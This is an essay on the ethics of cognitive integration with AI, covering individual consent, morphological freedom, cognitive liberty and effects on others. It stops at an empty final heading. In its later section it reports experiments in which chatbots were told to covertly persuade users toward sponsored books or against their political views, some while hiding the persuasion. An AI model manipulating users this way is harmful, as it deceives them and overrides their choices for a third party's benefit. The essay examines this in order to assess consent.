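# Individual consent and collective effects in cognitive integration with AI

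## What is cognitive integration with AI, and how common is it?

Cognitive integration with AI means relying on an AI system so regularly and closely that it does part of a person's remembering, judging or deciding. It ranges from habitual chatbot use to brain implants. People debate how far a person's consent justifies the practice, and when its effects on others call for collective governance, meaning binding rules that an association, employer, state or treaty makes for a whole group.

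An analyst at an investment firm might be deciding whether to use an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks on its own, for all drafting and judgement. The agent would read the company filings, write the reports and propose the ratings, and the analyst would only give final approval. This choice affects other people, even though it seems to be a private decision about how to work. A colleague is competing for the same promotion, clients act on the ratings, and junior staff learn the trade by watching how the analyst reasons. Because the agent needs access to the firm's files, a fault or an intruder could also expose people who have never heard of the agent.

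### Degrees of integration

The analyst could stop well short of full delegation, or in principle go further. Six degrees are worth telling apart.

| Degree | What the AI does | How easily the person can stop | Who controls updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occasional use | Answers a question or rewrites a paragraph now and then | At once, at almost no cost | The vendor, though the user can switch to another |
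| Habitual reliance | Supplies much of the person's daily recall, first drafts and second opinions | At any time, but work slows and old routines take effort to rebuild | The vendor, or an employer that picks the tool |
| Delegation to agents | Plans and carries out whole tasks, settling smaller decisions on the way | With difficulty: the person has to take back work whose details only the agent handled | The vendor, while the employer often sets the agent's permissions |
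| Always-on wearables | Listens or watches through the day, stores what it picks up and offers prompts | By taking the device off, though the stored record may stay with the company | The maker, usually over the network |
| Non-invasive brain–computer interfaces | Turn signals from sensors on the scalp into commands or feedback | By taking the headset off | The maker of the device and its decoding software |
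| Implants | Turn signals from electrodes in or on the brain into commands | By switching the device off and losing the function it provides; removal takes surgery | The maker, within limits that a medical regulator sets |

Occasional use falls below the threshold for integration, since the person's thinking would go on much the same without it. The lower rows of the table bring the machine physically closer to the person, but physical closeness is a poor guide to how much of the thinking the machine does. In January 2024, Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down, became the first person to receive an implant from Elon Musk's company Neuralink. As Vance describes it in *The Merge*, Arbaugh looks at a chessboard on a screen, works out an attack and uses the device to move the piece by thinking about where the cursor should go. The analyst, with nothing in or on the body, would hand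 over far more judgement than Arbaugh, who chooses the moves himself.

As the last column shows, someone other than the user can change the system at every degree of integration, and the user may learn of the change only from its effects. An analyst who has spent a year learning when to trust one version of a model may find that a different version has replaced it behind the same interface. This also applies to brain–computer interfaces. The philosopher Register (2025) points out in *The Depth of the Body* that the software that decodes brain activity needs a lot of computing power. An implant may therefore send its signals to outside hardware for much of the work, and some of that processing could move to a company's remote servers.

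The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission, also addresses this point in *Governing neuro-AI*, a September 2026 statement from the Ethics Advice Mechanism. It describes the devices, data pipelines, models, cloud services and business practices behind such products as one infrastructure, and argues that personal data rules alone will not be enough to govern it. The group is most worried about systems that could infer a person's hidden mental states and adjust to them in a continuous loop. It accepts that many of these capabilities "remain unevenly developed".

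### The extended mind

Clark and Chalmers (1998) argued in *The extended mind* that the boundary between a tool and its user's mind is not so clear. They imagined two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he needs to know in a notebook that he always carries, so he looks up the address there. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it. They argued that the notebook plays the same role for Otto that memory plays for Inga, so he also had the belief before he looked it up, and part of what he believes is stored outside his body. A notebook counts only if its owner, like Otto, relies on it constantly, can consult it easily and automatically trusts what it contains. Clark and Chalmers added, more tentatively, that the owner must have consciously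 accepted each entry at some earlier time and that the entry must be there as a result.

The philosopher Brie Gertler separates two claims in the argument. The first is that outside devices can do some of a person's mental processing, as a calculator might for someone who always carries and uses it. The second, which Gertler considers more contentious, is that particular beliefs can be located outside the brain. An AI assistant with a long memory of its user could fit both claims, because it stores notes and also processes them.

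If that is right, altering or removing someone's assistant begins to look like interfering with the person rather than with a product. This strengthens the user's claim to be left alone, as well as their complaint against a vendor who changes the system without their consent.

AI fits the notebook case worst on the tentative fourth condition. Otto put everything in his notebook himself, whereas the analyst's agent produces judgements that the analyst has never considered, by a method that the vendor can revise. One could drop the condition, since people hold many beliefs that they never consciously accepted. But then a company could, in effect, write directly into its customers' minds, and people who find the thesis attractive for Otto may find it less attractive here.

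Register's test for what counts as part of the body does not depend on settling where the mind ends. Under this test, a thing is part of the body, in the sense that carries moral rights, only if its role in the body's workings is lasting or hard to replace. Sharpening someone's pencil while they nap does not violate their bodily integrity, even if they do all their thinking on paper, because a pencil is so easy to replace. Decoding software that keeps running as a company swaps one server for another can meet the condition, though a particular server does not. The company may then maintain or replace its machines freely, so long as it does not disrupt or manipulate the process that the user depends on.

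Register is writing about bodies and brain–computer interfaces, so applying the test to office software stretches it somewhat, but it gives a sensible result for the analyst. An agent that a rival product could replace within a week is a tool. It is less obvious whether the agent is still a tool after ten years, when it has a store of personal history that no other product can read.

### How many people rely on AI at work

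No large survey measures cognitive integration itself. Pollsters ask how often people use AI, which is easier to answer than how much they rely on it to make judgements.

The US has good data on how often employees use AI at work. Kemp (2026), in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, reports that 53% of US employees surveyed by the polling firm Gallup in the third quarter of 2026 used AI at work at least a few times a year, and 16% used it daily. According to Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises*, the shares were 45% and 10% a year earlier, when Gallup surveyed 23,068 employed adults. Daily use therefore grew by more than half in a year, while the total number of users grew by less than a fifth. Chalfant (2026), in *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace*, reports that 28% of employees used AI at least weekly in a two-year study by Gallup and two workforce organisations.

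Daily use is the closest proxy for habitual reliance, but it probably overstates how common that reliance is. Someone who has a chatbot tidy one email each morning counts toward the 16%. The figure also leaves out AI use outside work. Another Gallup finding suggests that habitual reliance is less common than daily use. Frequent users say they spend less time searching and writing since they took up AI, but most report no change in mental effort. If AI had taken over much of their judging and deciding, one might expect them to notice. They might not, though, because people are not especially reliable judges of their own mental effort, or they might have spent the freed effort on something else.

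*AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026), a Northeastern University survey of 38,375 US adults in the summer of 2026, gives a better sign of depth. It found that 45% of workers used AI at work at least once a month. A third of all workers both did so and said it saved them an hour or more a week. Only 9% said it saved them eight hours or more, about a working day, and this group accounted for more than half of all the hours saved. Hours saved don't measure how much judgement people hand over, since a person can save a day a week on formatting. But if habitual reliance and delegation to agents are common in any group, it is probably this one. Reported savings also rise steeply with education, income and seniority, so the heaviest users are disproportionately people whose judgement others already depend on.

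### Brain implants: numbers, purposes and ambitions

Implants attract much of the public attention but involve very few people. *China’s Brain–Computer Interface Sector Gains Momentum as 120 Patients Live With Implants* (Yicai Global, December 2026) reports that about 120 patients in China had lived with an implanted brain–computer interface for more than a month. *中国脑机接口植入患者人数已达120人* (科技区角, 2026), a Chinese trade report that gave the same figure in November, cautions that it is not a count of commercial users. The patients come from several teams, and two trial programmes alone had carried out more than 80 implantations. Only one of the devices, NEO, is on sale, and surgeons had completed 14 commercial implantations of it by 5 December.

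Outside China, Neuralink says it has worked with more than 30 participants, and its American competitor Synchron had implanted devices in 10 paralysed patients by November 2025. Adding these to the Chinese figure gives roughly 160 people. This total is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the figures come from different dates and leave out other research groups.

The anonymous tracking site BCI Intel gives a much larger but weakly sourced figure of more than 200,000 people with any neural implant. Nearly all of them have stimulators that send electrical pulses into the brain to treat disease. These devices don't remember or decide anything for the patient, so they have little to do with cognitive integration, even though a broad definition of a brain–computer interface can include them. Non-invasive interfaces are more widespread than the decoding implants. Yicai Global reports at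 least several hundred thousand patients in China.

The decoding implants have a medical purpose. NEO is for people whose hands are paralysed by a spinal injury in the neck, and it uses their brain signals to drive an air-powered glove. The first commercial recipient, injured in a car accident ten years earlier, told Yicai that he could now pick up objects and pour water, and that he would like a lighter system with finer finger control. The hospital that performed the operation reported in follow-up results that 81.3% of trial participants had significantly better use of their arms and hands a year after surgery, even without the external equipment, so some of the benefit seems to come from recovery in the patient's own body.

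Neuralink's implant only translates the movements a paralysed person intends into commands for a computer; it does not restore movement, sensation or natural speech (Silverman, *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*). In November 2026 the company announced that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared it to begin a pivotal trial, a late-stage study that can support an application to sell a device. It does not yet have permission to market the implant.

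All of this is treatment, which restores some of what injury or disease took away. Enhancement would add to a healthy person's abilities, and no decoding implant for that purpose is on the market. According to the investment analysts at Contrary Research, Neuralink plans to explore voluntary implants for cognitive or physical enhancement once the technology has a record of clinical safety. Vance presents Arbaugh as an early sign of "the Merge", a Silicon Valley name for the moment when human and artificial intelligence become one, though Arbaugh's implant only gave him a way to move a cursor.

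The ambitions are serious enough to attract large investments. Chinese companies in the field, which compete with American ones, had raised 9.5 billion yuan (about $1.4 billion) by mid-September 2026, nearly four times the total for all of 2025. If enhancement implants arrive, morphological freedom, the claimed right to modify one's own body and mind or to refuse modification, will be much harder to defend than in any current case. At the end of 2026, though, nearly everyone who integrates with AI does so through ordinary software on a computer or phone.

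### Three kinds of effect on others

An externality is a harm or benefit of a choice that falls on people who did not make it and that the chooser does not take into account. Economists use the term for effects like those of the analyst's choice on the colleague, the clients and everyone else it affects. For example, a driver who joins a busy road at rush hour considers their own journey but not the few seconds they add to the journey of every car behind.

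A positional good is something whose value to its holder depends on how much of it others have. Third place in the queue to view a flat is valuable because most applicants are further back, and nobody can move up without someone else moving down. A public good, by contrast, is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that is hard to stop anyone from using. A street lamp, for example, lights the pavement for everyone who walks past. Each resident would like the lamp but has little reason to pay for it alone.

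The effects of cognitive integration on other people fall into three kinds. A positional externality is the loss that one person's gain in relative standing imposes on competitors, such as the colleague who wanted the same promotion. An epistemic externality is an effect on the knowledge, skills or variety of views that others depend on, much of which behaves like a public good. The people who depend on these include clients who read several analysts to compare independent opinions, and juniors learning the trade. The effect can be a benefit, if the agent makes the published reports more accurate. A security externality is a risk of failure, intrusion, manipulation or lost control that one person's integration creates for others, including, in the analyst's case, everyone whose details are in the files the agent can open.

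## Why might individual consent be enough?

Being affected by a choice does not by itself give someone a say in it. Almost everything a person does affects somebody, and if everyone affected could object, individuals would have very little left to decide. Defenders of individual choice therefore favour the chooser by default, and expect anyone who wants to interfere to give the right kind of reason.

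John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) gives the classic account of when society may interfere with a person's choices. Under his harm principle, society may compel someone to act or refrain only to prevent harm to others, not for the person's own good. Mill wrote that "over his own body and mind, the individual is sovereign". Other people may argue or plead with someone who is making a mistake, but they may not use force, which for Mill included the pressure of public opinion as well as legal penalties.

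Suppose the analyst's colleagues think that relying on the agent is dulling the analyst's judgement. Under the harm principle they can say so, but the loss of skill alone would not justify a ban. Mill also did not think every loss to others justified interference. Someone who wins a post in an overcrowded profession benefits from the other applicants' disappointment, and Mill thought society should allow this unless the winner used fraud or force. So the colleague who misses the promotion has no grounds for complaint yet, though the clients and the people whose details are in the firm's files might.

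### Morphological freedom

The harm principle limits interference, but it doesn't explain why a person's body and mind deserve so much protection. Morphological freedom is one attempt at an explanation. The philosopher Max More first used the term for the ability to alter one's body through technology. Sandberg (2013), in *Morphological Freedom*, a text that began as a talk in 2001, turned it into a moral right and derived it from more familiar ones:

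1. People have a right to life, in the sense that others may not prevent them from surviving. Without it, no other right means anything.
2. They have a right to seek happiness, since there is little point in being free to live if the life has no chance of being a happy one.
3. Both of these require freedom. People have to act in order to survive, and they differ about what happiness is and how to reach it, so they need room to try different approaches.
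4. Freedom requires a right to one's own body, because anyone who can threaten a person's body can make that person obey.
5. Freedom and the right to one's body together imply a right to modify the body when the pursuit of happiness calls for it. Sandberg's examples run from dyeing one's hair to changing one's sex.
6. Thinking is not separate from the body, so freedom of thought implies freedom of brain activity. Preventing someone from changing their brain prevents them from reaching mental states that they could otherwise have had.

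The last step extends the argument to cognitive integration, at least for implants. It doesn't cover software on a laptop, but Sandberg similarly derives a right to own things from the premise that humans are technological beings who cannot survive without their tools. The analyst's agent fits more naturally under this right than under the right to one's body. That makes the analyst's claim weaker in practice, because most people accept far more regulation of property than of bodies.

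The derivation supports a presumptive right to modify oneself better than an absolute one. Survival requires some freedom of action, and freedom requires some control over one's body, but neither requires an unlimited amount. A critic could accept every step and still think the right gives way when the stakes for others are high enough.

Morphological freedom is a negative right, so others must not stop someone from turning their skin green, but they don't have to help. It also protects people who don't want to change, and Sandberg thinks this protection from forced medical treatment may be the most compelling reason to accept it. He imagines a health official who wants to save money by curing disabled people, including those who see their disability as part of who they are. He thinks a ban on forced treatment would not be enough, because the official could still call anyone who declined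 irresponsible and a waste of public money. An employer could say much the same about staff who would rather not use an AI agent.

Sandberg limits his argument to informed, consenting adults. He sets aside cases where it is unclear what the person really wants, including deliberate changes to the brain's motivational systems. He argues, reasonably, that every ethical system has hard cases at its edges. But an assistant that gradually shapes what its user wants seems closer to a change in motivation than to a cosmetic change like dyeing one's hair, so hard cases may be common with AI.

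Individual choice can also be defended without appealing to rights. In a later essay, *Morphological freedom and the limits to transforming the body*, Sandberg borrows Mill's phrase "experiments in living". Nobody can know in advance how a new modification will turn out, so people who try one produce information that more cautious people can use. Early adopters of AI agents produce this kind of information, and a rule that stopped them would also keep everyone else from learning from them. Sandberg suggests that early adopters might owe others a record of their experiences in return.

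### Shared mistakes

Sandberg's most practical argument is that mistakes do more harm when a central authority makes them. He points out that governments and large organisations, rather than individuals, have committed the worst misuses of biomedicine, and he thinks this is because central power "broadcasts" its errors. An authority's bad decision affects many people who have little recourse. Individuals may make mistakes just as often, but the consequences stay with the individual.

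Suppose a million people face the same decision, and each has a 1% chance of getting it wrong. If they decide separately, about 10,000 will get it wrong, give or take a hundred or so. If one official with the same 1% chance of error decides for all of them, the expected number of mistakes is still 10,000, but there is a 99% chance of no mistakes and a 1% chance of a million. Leaving the decision to individuals nearly eliminates the risk that everyone goes wrong at once, though it doesn't reduce the average number of mistakes. This is valuable if a society can absorb 10,000 failures and learn from them but could not absorb a million at once.

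People's mistakes average out across a population only if they are independent. The variance of the total number of mistakes is Np(1 − p)(1 + (N − 1)ρ), where N is the number of people, p is each person's chance of a mistake and ρ is the correlation between any two people's mistakes. With a million people who each have a 1% chance of a mistake, a correlation of 0.01 raises the standard deviation from about 100 to about 10,000.

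Sandberg's premise is therefore plausible for choices like tattoos or surgery, where each person picks their own procedure and practitioner. It is much less plausible when millions of people rely on one AI model. If the model misreads a certain kind of company filing, every analyst who uses it will get the same misreading. This would be a common-mode failure (many users failing at once because they depend on the same system). The supplier can also update the model for everyone on the same day. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (Bye and Kuhlmann, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI's retirement of its GPT-4o model in 2026 affected 800,000 users. Whether or not the decision was a mistake, it had the kind of reach that worried Sandberg, because it affected all of these users even though each had chosen the product individually.

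One reply is that regulators can also make mistakes that affect the whole population, by banning a useful model or requiring everyone to use a flawed one. These mistakes may be harder to escape than a supplier's, because a dissatisfied user can often switch products, whereas a law binds even people who would have chosen differently. A ban can also prevent people from finding evidence against it, since nobody gets to try what it forbids.

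This reply is convincing against rules that choose one answer for everybody. A single compulsory model, for example, would combine the dangers of a central supplier with those of a central regulator. The reply is weaker against rules that make people's choices more independent, such as a requirement to keep an old version available for a while after an update. That rule could also be a mistake, but the harm would mostly be the expense of running old models and some users staying on a version with known faults, and nobody would have to use the old version. So the error argument counts against uniformity, whether a company or a state imposes it, but not equally against all collective rules.

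### What Sandberg later conceded

In the 2013 text, Sandberg accepts that people have obligations to each other but says that these cannot overrule morphological freedom in any social circumstances. In the later essay, he describes this freedom as a liberty limited by "other moral duties or obligations". This is a large concession, because defenders of the right then have to say which duties limit it and how much.

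He also accepts that people can't tell much about the right's limits from the right alone, because the limits depend on why people have it. He draws on the philosopher Hopkins, who distinguishes several possible foundations. If the right rests on autonomy, it cannot cover changes that undermine autonomy. If it rests on a person's interests, it will rarely cover a wish to permanently reduce one's own mental capacities. Either foundation could count against cognitive integration if years of delegation left the analyst unable to judge a company without the agent, or to decide whether to keep using it.

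Sandberg concedes that some modifications are too dangerous to be worth doing. He doubts that outsiders can weigh the benefits, which may be artistic or spiritual, so he would look at how responsibly the person handles the risk. Someone who takes no precautions may not be competent to decide. He also suggests asking whether the person would still want the change if a medical professional could supervise it. Someone who wants the enhancement itself would welcome the help, but someone who wants pain or attention would not. A rough equivalent for the analyst might be to ask whether they would welcome an easy way to check the agent's work.

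Sandberg is fairly relaxed about how far people would go in enhancing themselves. In a survey he cites, between 35% and 54% of students were willing to enhance traits such as reflexes, rote memory or language ability, but only 13% would enhance their empathy and 9% their kindness. He takes this as a sign that people mostly want to improve while staying who they are. This is somewhat reassuring about deliberate enhancement, but less so about reliance on AI, which can grow out of many small conveniences without anyone deciding to change a trait.

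He also reports a concern that scientists who experiment on themselves could, by their example, push colleagues into taking the same risks, because research is usually done in teams. This could happen even though the scientists' own consent is as well informed as consent can be, since they know more about the experiment than anyone.

### Cognitive liberty

Cognitive liberty, the claimed right to control one's own mental processes, protects the mind directly, whereas morphological freedom covers it only because thinking depends on the body. Richard Glen Boire and Wrye Sententia developed the idea of cognitive liberty in the early 2000s, largely in opposition to drug laws, which they saw as government control over which states of mind people could enter. The legal scholar Nita Farahany later brought it to a wider audience in *The Battle for Your Brain* (2023), a book about devices that track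 and alter brain activity.

The legal theorist Jan Christoph Bublitz has done much to develop it as a legal concept. With Reinhard Merkel, he proposed a right to mental self-determination that would protect people from severe interference by the state or anyone else. *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies* (Tesink, Douglas and colleagues, 2024) lists Bublitz and Merkel's examples of such interference: subliminal images, spiking someone's drink with a drug that acts on the brain, and magnetic brain stimulation without consent.

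Like morphological freedom, cognitive liberty supports people who refuse. *AI as IA* (2025), which examines AI as a means of human enhancement, discusses workplace devices that monitor or boost attention. If people have a right to let their minds wander occasionally at work, perhaps to relieve boredom, pressure to use such a device could infringe that right. A junior analyst who wants to keep writing reports unaided could make a similar claim.

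Bye and Kuhlmann apply cognitive liberty to chatbots. They argue that regulators, AI companies and clinicians treat people who have long, personal exchanges with an AI as confused by default, though many of these users, including neurodivergent people, know what they are talking to and find that it helps them think. Bye and Kuhlmann accept that some chatbots exploit people and that children and people in crisis can come to serious harm. But they object that institutions consider the harm of wrongly permitting this kind of use and ignore the harm of wrongly restricting it. They think anyone who disrupts a system that a person actively reasons with owes a justification in proportion to what the person loses, even if the system is only an aid and not part of the person's mind.

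They are right that both kinds of error do harm. It is less clear that cognitive liberty helps the people who lost GPT-4o. It is a right against interference, which requires others to leave a person's thinking alone, and OpenAI could say that it merely stopped providing a service. The person who wants green skin cannot demand that someone keep selling the dye. To argue that the model's retirement violated their rights, users need a further premise. They could claim a positive right to continued supply, which goes well beyond what Sandberg defends, or that the model had become part of their minds, so that withdrawing it took something from them.

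### Does the right cover software outside the body?

If minds can extend into notebooks and devices, as Clark and Chalmers argued, then the right to mental integrity, which protects people from interference with their minds that they have not agreed to, might cover those things too. Tesink and colleagues work out what this would imply, without endorsing the extended-mind thesis themselves. On most views, chemically altering the brain circuits that hold Inga's memory of the museum's address would clearly violate her right. If the notebook where Otto keeps the address plays the same role for him, tearing out that page would violate his right in the same way. By the same reasoning, tampering with someone's phone could, in principle, be as serious as tampering with their brain.

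The real case of a woman known as Patient R makes this more persuasive. She had an implant that detected epileptic activity and warned her of coming seizures, and she described gaining new abilities to act that seemed inseparable from the device. After several years, the manufacturer ran short of money and forced her to have it removed. The emotional harm lasted for years. If the mind is only in the brain, the removal wronged her because of the distress it caused, but Tesink and colleagues argue that if the device was part of her mind, the removal was a violation in itself, however she felt afterwards.

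External AI arguably deserves the same protection. If a person depends on it to remember or judge as they would depend on their own brain, it is hard to see why its being outside the skull should decide whether others may interfere with it.

There are several reasons to resist the thesis. Tesink and colleagues report an argument by Buller that what matters morally about a person remains tied to the body and its sensations, even if the mind extends further. DeMarco and Ford point out that consciousness is internal and that external things are easier to replace. Otto can recover a torn notebook page from a photocopy, but nobody keeps a copy of Inga's memories. The thesis also implies that imprisonment could violate mental integrity in much the same way as altering a prisoner's brain, since prisons take away people's phones and familiar surroundings. Some readers will conclude that prisons are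 worse than they thought, and others that the argument is flawed.

Ownership is a further difficulty. Register starts from the principle that nobody may own any part of another person. If the analyst's agent were part of the analyst, a company that owned it would own part of a person. Register avoids this problem for brain–computer interfaces by distinguishing the running software from the replaceable servers, though the company might still have a duty to keep backup servers ready in case of a fire or power cut. The distinction makes sense for software that decodes one person's brain signals, but it works badly for a large language model. Millions of people use the same model, so if each had bodily rights over it, the company could not permissibly change it without everyone's agreement. The user's stored history and settings are better candidates for protection, because they are personal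 and often hard to replace.

The user would also take on responsibility for the agent's mistakes. An analyst who says that the agent is part of their mind can hardly blame someone else for its bad ratings.

The extended-mind thesis also affects how much a person's consent covers. In *Varieties of (Extended) Thought Manipulation*, Carter (2020) imagines that Otto chooses an implant that keeps his calendar in the cloud. An update then adds public holidays without his knowledge. Carter argues that fitting the implant did not violate Otto's rights but the update did, because it gave him beliefs that his own faculties had no part in forming. On Carter's account, a belief is not truly one's own if it bypassed one's faculties and one cannot easily give it up. The holidays seem a weak example, since Otto could presumably delete them once he noticed.

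Carter's other cases are more troubling. In one, an update deletes stored information that an algorithm classifies as unimportant, using criteria that are unclear to users. In another, Otto has far too little time to understand an update before accepting it, and afterwards he can't tell his own plans from the algorithm's suggestions. Someone who thinks consent should settle these matters has good reason to agree with Carter here. Requiring consent is meant to keep the person in control, and agreeing to a device once does not give its maker permission to rewrite what it stores.

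Protecting a device as if it were part of the brain therefore seems most justified for an implant like Patient R's, which served only her and which she could not simply replace. The case is weak for ordinary office software, apart from the personal record it holds. The analyst still has a strong claim against outsiders who want to read or alter that record, but it is closer to a claim to privacy and property than to bodily integrity.

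### Dependence on other people

Some critics object that morphological freedom treats people as more separate than they are. In *Morphological Freedom and the Question of Responsibility and Representation in Transhumanism*, Fuller (2016) traces liberal rights to John Locke's assumption that people are roughly equal in their abilities and vulnerabilities. Because everyone is limited in some way, people need each other about equally, which gives them a reason to agree on common rules. If people could modify themselves radically, they might no longer be roughly equal. Fuller also asks how a society would divide resources among beings with very different needs, a question that a right to modify oneself does not answer.

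This is speculative for now, because nobody has modified themselves enough to stop needing other people. But a mild version may already apply at the investment firm. Senior analysts used to need juniors to draft reports, and juniors needed seniors to teach them. A senior analyst with a capable agent needs juniors less, but the juniors still need just as much teaching.

Other critics focus on the circumstances in which people choose. Sandberg's later essay reports the disability scholar Wolbring's objection that a merely negative right favours the most able, because they tend to set the standard that everyone else has to meet. Carrico argues that consent means little unless people also have things like trustworthy information, a guaranteed income and health care. Sandberg replies that this is mostly the familiar dispute between liberals and social democrats about justice, not a disagreement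 about what morphological freedom is. That may be right about the definition, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether someone's consent justifies the result, because a person who agrees to an implant to keep their job consents less freely than one who could comfortably say no.

A right to modify oneself also doesn't settle what other people must accept. The mathematician Paul Erdős took amphetamines for the last 25 years of his life, and his colleagues accepted his theorems anyway, because in mathematics it only matters whether a proof is correct. Sports bodies forbid the same kind of drug. Sandberg worries that such differences between fields are arbitrary. But a sports body that excludes a competitor only denies them a place in the race, and they can still take the drug. Similarly, the analyst may be free to use any agent at home, while the firm keeps it away from client files and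 clients insist on ratings by a human. The sports body, the firm and the clients are exercising their own freedom to choose whom they deal with and on what terms.

The no-harm conditions that advocates attach to the right don't resolve this. The political candidate Zoltan Istvan presented the Transhumanist Bill of Rights at the US Capitol in December 2015. As quoted by the Center for Genetics and Society, it would let people do what they like with their bodies and intelligence "so long as it doesn't hurt anyone". But the colleague and the analyst would disagree about whether a lost promotion counts as being hurt.

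The freedom of institutions also creates a problem for people who refuse. An analyst who objects to using an AI agent can leave a firm that requires it, but if every firm requires it, they can no longer work as an analyst, even though nobody has forced them to do anything. Sandberg saw this problem in the case of disabled people, and he asked for legal protection against discrimination as well as a ban on forced treatment. Protection against discrimination goes further than a right to be left alone, because it restricts what employers and officials may do to people they would rather not accommodate. Without at least some binding rules of this kind, Sandberg's freedom not to change would not be worth much.

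## What makes consent to integration valid?

A right to modify oneself protects only choices that are really one's own, so anyone who relies on it needs an account of valid consent. The most developed account comes from medicine, where the person usually must have the relevant information, have the capacity to decide, choose voluntarily and be able to withdraw later. The analyst seems to meet all four conditions: she is a competent adult who has read about the AI agent, wants to use it and can close the program at any time. But these conditions were developed largely for operations and drugs, which stay the same after the patient agrees to them, whereas an AI system can change after the user agrees to it and can also change how the user judges it.

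### Information

Nobody can tell the analyst how ten years of delegating to such agents will affect their judgement, because nobody has yet done it for that long. Even less is known about brain devices. Bublitz, Chandler and colleagues (2025), in *A Moratorium on Implantable Non-Medical Neurotech*, argue that the medium- and long-term mental effects of repeated brain stimulation outside medicine are largely unknown, and that this seriously undermines informed decisions. Studies of patients may not reveal these effects, because consumers would use the devices in different patterns and without a doctor's supervision. They cite smartphones as a warning, since researchers still disagree about how particular apps affect attention and memory, years after nearly everyone bought a phone. Besides a moratorium on sales, they propose a compulsory Mental Impact Assessment, which would look for subtle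 effects on thought and emotion under realistic conditions before a device goes on sale.

Ignorance does not always invalidate consent, though. The first people to join a trial of a new implant can't know its long-term effects either, and *Mind the gap*, a paper on the oversight of such trials, treats that uncertainty as something researchers can disclose. A person can validly accept a risk they know they are taking, but their consent is in question if the supplier lets them think there is no risk. If a vendor tells the analyst how many hours the agent saves but not that its effect on unaided skill is unknown, the analyst has learned less than a trial participant would.

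Updates to a system like Carter's calendar implant raise a separate problem, because even a well-informed user has only learned about the current version. If users had to consent to every security fix, they would soon stop reading the requests. It seems more reasonable to ask again when an update changes what the system remembers, what it may do unprompted or whose interests it serves. The last of these changes matters most, because the user may have no way of noticing it.

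### Influence that users don't notice

The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we turn to AI systems* (2026) proposes that for influence to be compatible with a person's autonomy, the person must in principle be able to notice it, weigh it against their own goals and contest it. This test does not require freedom from all influence, which would also rule out the influence of teachers and friends. Several recent experiments are relevant to whether AI assistance meets this test.

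Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 frequent readers of eBooks to choose a book from a real catalogue. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the titles as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page and others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models. The researchers then asked whether the system had favoured any books, and if so which. The detection score in the table is the share of the books a participant named that were sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

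| How the system promoted sponsored books | Participants who chose a sponsored book | Average detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books shown first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

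Choosing at random would have produced a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Placing sponsored books first made little difference, but the rate more than doubled when the chatbot was told to persuade, even though the screen looked identical. A supplier could make this kind of change overnight, and fewer than a quarter of the participants in the persuasion group noticed any bias.

The stakes were low, however. When the researchers offered a dollar instead of the book, between 61% and 70% of each group took the dollar, so most people can't have cared much which book they got. It is also unclear how far consent failed in the labelled group, since they knew that the chatbot was promoting some titles and may simply have liked what it recommended. Still, their choices did not differ significantly from those of people who had no warning, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes that disclosure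 will protect users.

Political opinions moved much less in the longest of these experiments. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built their own chatbot and had 3,160 registered voters use it for four weeks to become familiar with it. For the next eight weeks, one group used a version instructed to argue against each user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. The others kept the normal version, and some of them had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

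Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The single open conversation shifted it by 0.36 standard deviations, roughly ten times as much. The researchers estimate that if the question had been a ballot proposal, the covert persuasion would have moved the vote by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

Covert persuasion worked poorly partly because the chatbot seldom had a chance to attempt it. The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never came across the subject, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. But rarity can't be the whole explanation, because the estimated effect on people who did receive the arguments was only 0.068 standard deviations, probably because passing remarks are a weak form of persuasion.

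Users in the covert group also seem to have partly noticed the influence. On average, they rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them, and they were less inclined to keep using it after the study. Velez and colleagues conclude that it may be difficult to make influence both strong and hidden through a chatbot's instructions alone. The bookshop results partly fit this, since hiding the sales pitch cut its success by about a third.

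The analyst's situation is more like the bookshop experiment than the political one, because the analyst uses the agent to decide what to think of a company, whereas people rarely open a chatbot to discuss basic income. If the vendor biased the agent towards certain companies, it could sway the analyst each time they wrote a report. Professional knowledge might make the analyst harder to sway than someone picking a free book, though neither experiment tested professionals.

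Writing with AI may also steer people in ways that have little to do with argument. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied an assistant that suggested text whenever a writer paused for about two seconds and always leaned either for or against social media. They analysed 1,291 writing sessions and interviewed 19 people while replaying their sessions. The suggestions often arrived before writers had worked out their own ideas, so they switched from thinking of points to deciding whether they agreed with the ones on the screen. The topics of the suggestions strongly predicted the topics of the finished essays, even after allowing for text that writers had accepted directly. The writers still felt fully in control because they could always edit the result.

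This study set out to trace how influence happens, not to measure how far opinions shifted, and its assistant ran on an old model related to GPT-3. But the study describes a feeling of control that the analyst would probably also report about giving "final approval". *First Impressions (2026)* examined AI summaries shown alongside customer reviews. Participants mostly said they trusted the reviews more, but the summaries were the more influential source about twice as often as participants ranked them that way. People who distrust AI may therefore still misjudge how much it affects them.

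The evidence that AI influences users' opinions is mixed. In *Beyond One-Way Influence (2025)*, people who debated a chatbot reported almost no change in their opinions. The effect seems to depend heavily on the task, and it is probably largest when people come to the AI for an answer and have no firm view. Agreeing to an AI's help in those circumstances doesn't amount to agreeing to be steered, and people can hardly object to steering they don't notice.

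### Capacity and transformative experience

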